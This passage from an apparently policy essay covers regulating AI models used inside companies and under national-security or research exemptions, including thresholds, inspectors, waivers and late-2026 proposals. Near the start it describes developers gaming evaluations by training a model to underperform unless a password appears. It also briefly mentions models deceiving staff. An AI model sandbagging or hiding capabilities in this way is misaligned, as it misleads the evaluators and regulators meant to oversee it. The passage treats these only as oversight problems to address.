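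The FDA also has leverage because a drug company eventually needs its permission to sell, whereas a company that keeps a model in-house needs nobody's permission. One penalty that Kwon and Casper list would give regulators some of that leverage by barring a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal ones comply. This could work on today's leading developers, which all sell models, but not on a company that never planned to sell any.

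Yew and colleagues describe how developers could also game the tests by choosing benchmarks that make a model look weak, or by training it to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. They compare the password trick to the devices Volkswagen used to reduce its cars' emissions during official tests. A developer could also use a model above the computing threshold to train a smaller one below it that performs nearly as well. Yew and colleagues want technical standards to specify meaningful benchmarks and how to count computing power when many separate devices share the training.

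The strongest argument against testing before use is that few people can do it well. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that some models had become so powerful that they were getting harder to evaluate, and that proper testing takes highly qualified specialists and enough time. If the threshold for required testing is low, those specialists would be tied up with harmless university projects. Raising it avoids this but leaves out crude hiring tools and face matchers, whose danger depends on how people use them.

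### Duties at the crossing

Recital 24 of the AI Act brings a military tool under the Act when the police start using it, but nobody has to announce the change. A stronger version could require the military to notify a supervisory authority before handing over the tool, and the police to wait until someone has tested it for the new purpose. In an emergency, the police could start at once and seek approval within a day, as they already can with live facial recognition.

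The supervisor would need something to assess, so an intelligence service could keep a sealed file on each tool, recording its data sources, test results and known error rates. The supervisor would open the file only if the tool left the service. Most tools probably never leave, so most of these files would go unread. But writing a file during development takes much less work than reconstructing one later, and the service has its own reasons to know how often a tool is wrong.

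Under the AI Act, making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system can trigger a provider's duties for a deployer. Yew and colleagues predict that some deployers will steer a model with carefully written prompts instead of retraining it, so that they can deny having modified it substantially, even if the effect is the same. Providers have an incentive to define a product's purpose narrowly, because they can then pass their duties to any customer who uses it for something else. A trigger based on the new user and the new purpose, whether or not the system has changed technically, would avoid disputes over whether prompting counts as a substantial modification.

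Kwon and Casper describe a similar option for AI systems used inside a company, where integrating a system into a new high-stakes application could trigger an assessment. An AI research assistant would then be assessed on the day it gained control of live servers, instead of at the next quarterly report.

Duties to reassess a model when something leaves an exempt use work better for whole tools than for their outputs. If an intelligence service gives the police only a name, every tip its software helped produce would trigger a reassessment, and the service might share fewer tips. The problem is worse inside an AI company, because an internal agent may write thousands of pieces of code for the next model, each of which could trigger the duty.

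### Putting numbers on internal use

California and New York do not define "extensively" in their rules on internal use. Kwon and Casper describe two kinds of test that could replace it. Functional criteria are based on whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Mechanical thresholds are based on a measured quantity, such as the total computing power the company has used to run the model.

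Functional criteria match the danger more closely, but a regulator has to trust the company's description. A count is easier to verify and harder to game, though it can catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. The limits in this table are illustrative.

| Measure | Possible limit | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to run the model | A yearly total | Summarising every staff meeting may use more than one agent that edits security software |
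| Number of users | 100 employees | A few researchers can create more risk than thousands of occasional users, and other AI systems may use the model too |
| Permissions | No access to live systems or training runs | Permissions change often, and a company can divide them among several agents |
| Share of research work | Half of all new code | Lines of code are a poor measure of who made the important decisions |

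Going by Amodei's figure of about 90 percent, a limit of half would already cover Anthropic, even if AI directed none of its research. Stix and colleagues suggest the narrower measure of capping the share of critical code that an internal system may write autonomously and strictly reviewing that code before anyone uses it. They also want access rules to treat AI systems as users, which would solve part of the problem in the second row.

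American chemicals law offers a way to set limits without choosing one number for everybody. A manufacturer that wants to test a new substance with a few customers can ask the Environmental Protection Agency to exempt it from the usual notice. The application must state the maximum quantity, how many people will receive the substance, how many will come into contact with it, and how long the trial will last. It must also explain how the trial differs from full commercial production.

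An AI developer could make a similar declaration for a new internal model, stating for example that fifty researchers will use it for three months with no access to live systems. If its use exceeded any of these limits, the full duties would begin. Kwon and Casper note that a model can gradually go from an experiment to something a company relies on daily without anyone deciding to deploy it, and a declaration would help with this problem. The company would also find it harder to call the model a prototype a year later.

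The declared limits would work best with functional criteria. A simple count could trigger a short notice to the regulator, and the functional criteria could then determine how much testing the model needs. The regulator could check the count against the company's usage logs. Kwon and Casper describe a related option in which companies would keep auditable records of system changes, capability evaluations and incidents.

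Developers would object that any number goes out of date. As models become more efficient, a fixed amount of computing power supports more research, so a limit that is sensible in 2027 may be far too high in 2029. A legislature could let a regulator adjust the limits, but companies would then have to plan around rules that might change every year. Some companies would also keep each copy of a model just under the limit, so the limit would have to apply to all copies combined.

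### Inspectors inside the exempt context

A legislature can leave national security outside its general AI law and still require equivalent rules for it. The 2024 American security framework did roughly this, but the officer who granted waivers worked for the agency that wanted them. A stronger design would use cleared inspectors who answer to someone else, such as an independent commissioner or a committee of legislators. The inspectors could read test records and repeat some of the tests. The committee could question officials in secret and cut a programme's funding.

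Stix and colleagues propose a version for AI companies. An internal team tests each new system and writes a technical report. A separate board then decides which employees, if any, may use the system and for what work. The board could start with outside experts and add government officials once models are capable enough to concern national security. It could review patterns of use every day and require security clearances for staff with full access. Stix and colleagues concede that an external board may fail if others can overrule or disband it, and point to what happened to an earlier OpenAI board. A board with a legal basis would be harder to remove.

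Nuclear power is the usual model for on-site inspection. According to Kwon and Casper, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at American plants and have real-time access to monitoring data. This is good evidence that a regulator can inspect a sensitive facility without publishing its secrets.

The comparison fails in other ways. A reactor stays in one place, while staff can copy a model in minutes. Engineers know which temperatures and pressures are dangerous in a reactor, but no instrument measures how close a model is to deceiving staff. The commission licenses each plant before it operates, so it knows where they all are, whereas no AI regulator has a complete list of internal models. This standard example of strict inspection also has a military exemption, since the commission does not license the reactors on the Navy's submarines, which the Navy and the Energy Department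 oversee themselves.

An inspector also needs the right instructions. Illinois's audits will cover whether a company followed its procedures. An inspector with the same instructions at an intelligence service could approve a well-documented system that is often wrong. Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third parties to assess AI risks. The AI Act limits outside assessment for now because few certifiers have enough experience.

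Agencies reasonably fear that each new inspector could leak secrets. The public worries that inspectors who share an agency's secrets, and perhaps its career paths, will come to share its views without anyone outside being able to tell. The Government Accountability Office's October report may partly address both concerns, since it published general findings about Pentagon AI projects.

### Waivers that expire

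An organisation that relies on the AI Act's national security or research exclusion files nothing. A legislature could require a waiver instead. A named official would sign a short statement of the system's purpose, and the waiver would lapse after a year unless renewed. The regulator would publish the number of waivers in force in each field, without naming the systems, so that legislators could question a sharp rise, such as police and security bodies going from five waivers one year to 200 the next.

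The United States already uses both public disclosure and time limits, but for different exceptions. Civilian agencies publish summaries of the AI safeguards they waive, and the exception that lets a security agency keep using an offending supplier lasts at most a year.

What a company states on the form matters more than the count. Yew and colleagues recommend adding criteria that keep exemptions aligned with their original purpose. For research, the form could require the kind of facts that judges weighed in the whaling case, such as whether the scale of the work fits its stated aim. A company would have to disclose how many employees use the system and whether any product depends on it. At present, a company that stretches the word "research" may be practising avoision. If it had to disclose these facts, stretching the word would often mean making a false statement, which is much easier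 to prosecute.

A waiver does not make a system safer, and officials may renew waivers routinely. The number of waivers can also mislead, because one might cover a translation tool and another fifty targeting systems. An adversary could learn something from a sudden rise in that number, though publishing the figures a year late and in broad categories would reduce that risk.

Research would need less demanding terms. A doctoral student shouldn't have to renew a form every year to keep a small model, so the scheme could require waivers only for models above a certain level of capability and let each waiver last as long as the project. Even then, it would partly defeat the purpose of Article 2(6), because scientists would again have to tell officials what they are studying.

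### Proposals from late 2026

The main proposals of late 2026 cover AI companies' own development and use of models. The least demanding was the White House accord of 29 September, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A week earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

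Dario Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. The evaluators would have access like an employee's, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. The speed limits would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

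That wait would apply when a company uses an internal model to build its successor, a step existing laws hardly address. It would give evaluators time to find a fault before the model passed it on. But the law would have to define "much stronger", and a company could try to avoid the wait by upgrading its model in many small steps. The evaluators might notice this, so there is reason to adopt the two measures together.

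David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that a large company wants rules that its smaller competitors can't afford. It has some merit, since Anthropic already hosts evaluators and others would have to start. But some of Anthropic's proposals would constrain it too. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework Anthropic published in June, would require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. The framework would also let the government block risky models.

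Competition between countries is the harder objection. InternetUA reports that the American and Chinese governments have both rejected calls to slow down, saying it would put them at a disadvantage. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. A shorter wait would be less of a disadvantage than a pause, but if only American companies observe it, their foreign competitors still gain two or three months with each much stronger model.

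Hungary's plan relies on public officials. Zoltán Tanács, the science and technology minister, wants a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts to join companies' work during development and testing. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) reports that the team would assess risks and could slow or stop development of a model it considered too dangerous. Tanács welcomed Amodei's similar ideas but argued that voluntary commitments from companies are not enough.

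The Hungarian team would need powers that the EU doesn't clearly have. The AI Act excludes development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service, so letting officials stop work at that stage would probably require an amendment. Most of the leading developers are American, and the EU's main leverage over them is access to its market. A company could respond by training the model at home, then selling it in Europe later or not selling it there at all.

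The United Kingdom plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" among governments. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These topics overlap with several of the designs above, but the compact would bind companies only if countries then passed laws. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so critics who want binding rules may have to wait for both.

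None of these three proposals appears to cover military use. Amodei's five elements don't mention it, Bede reports nothing about it in the Hungarian plan, and it is not among the compact's announced topics. The omission is unsurprising, because the EU lacks the power to regulate national security and a compact that let outsiders inspect armies would attract fewer signatures. Rules on developers could still help indirectly, because a company would have tested a general-purpose model before selling it to a defence ministry. But they would not govern a version that the ministry retrained on its own network, or how its officers used it.
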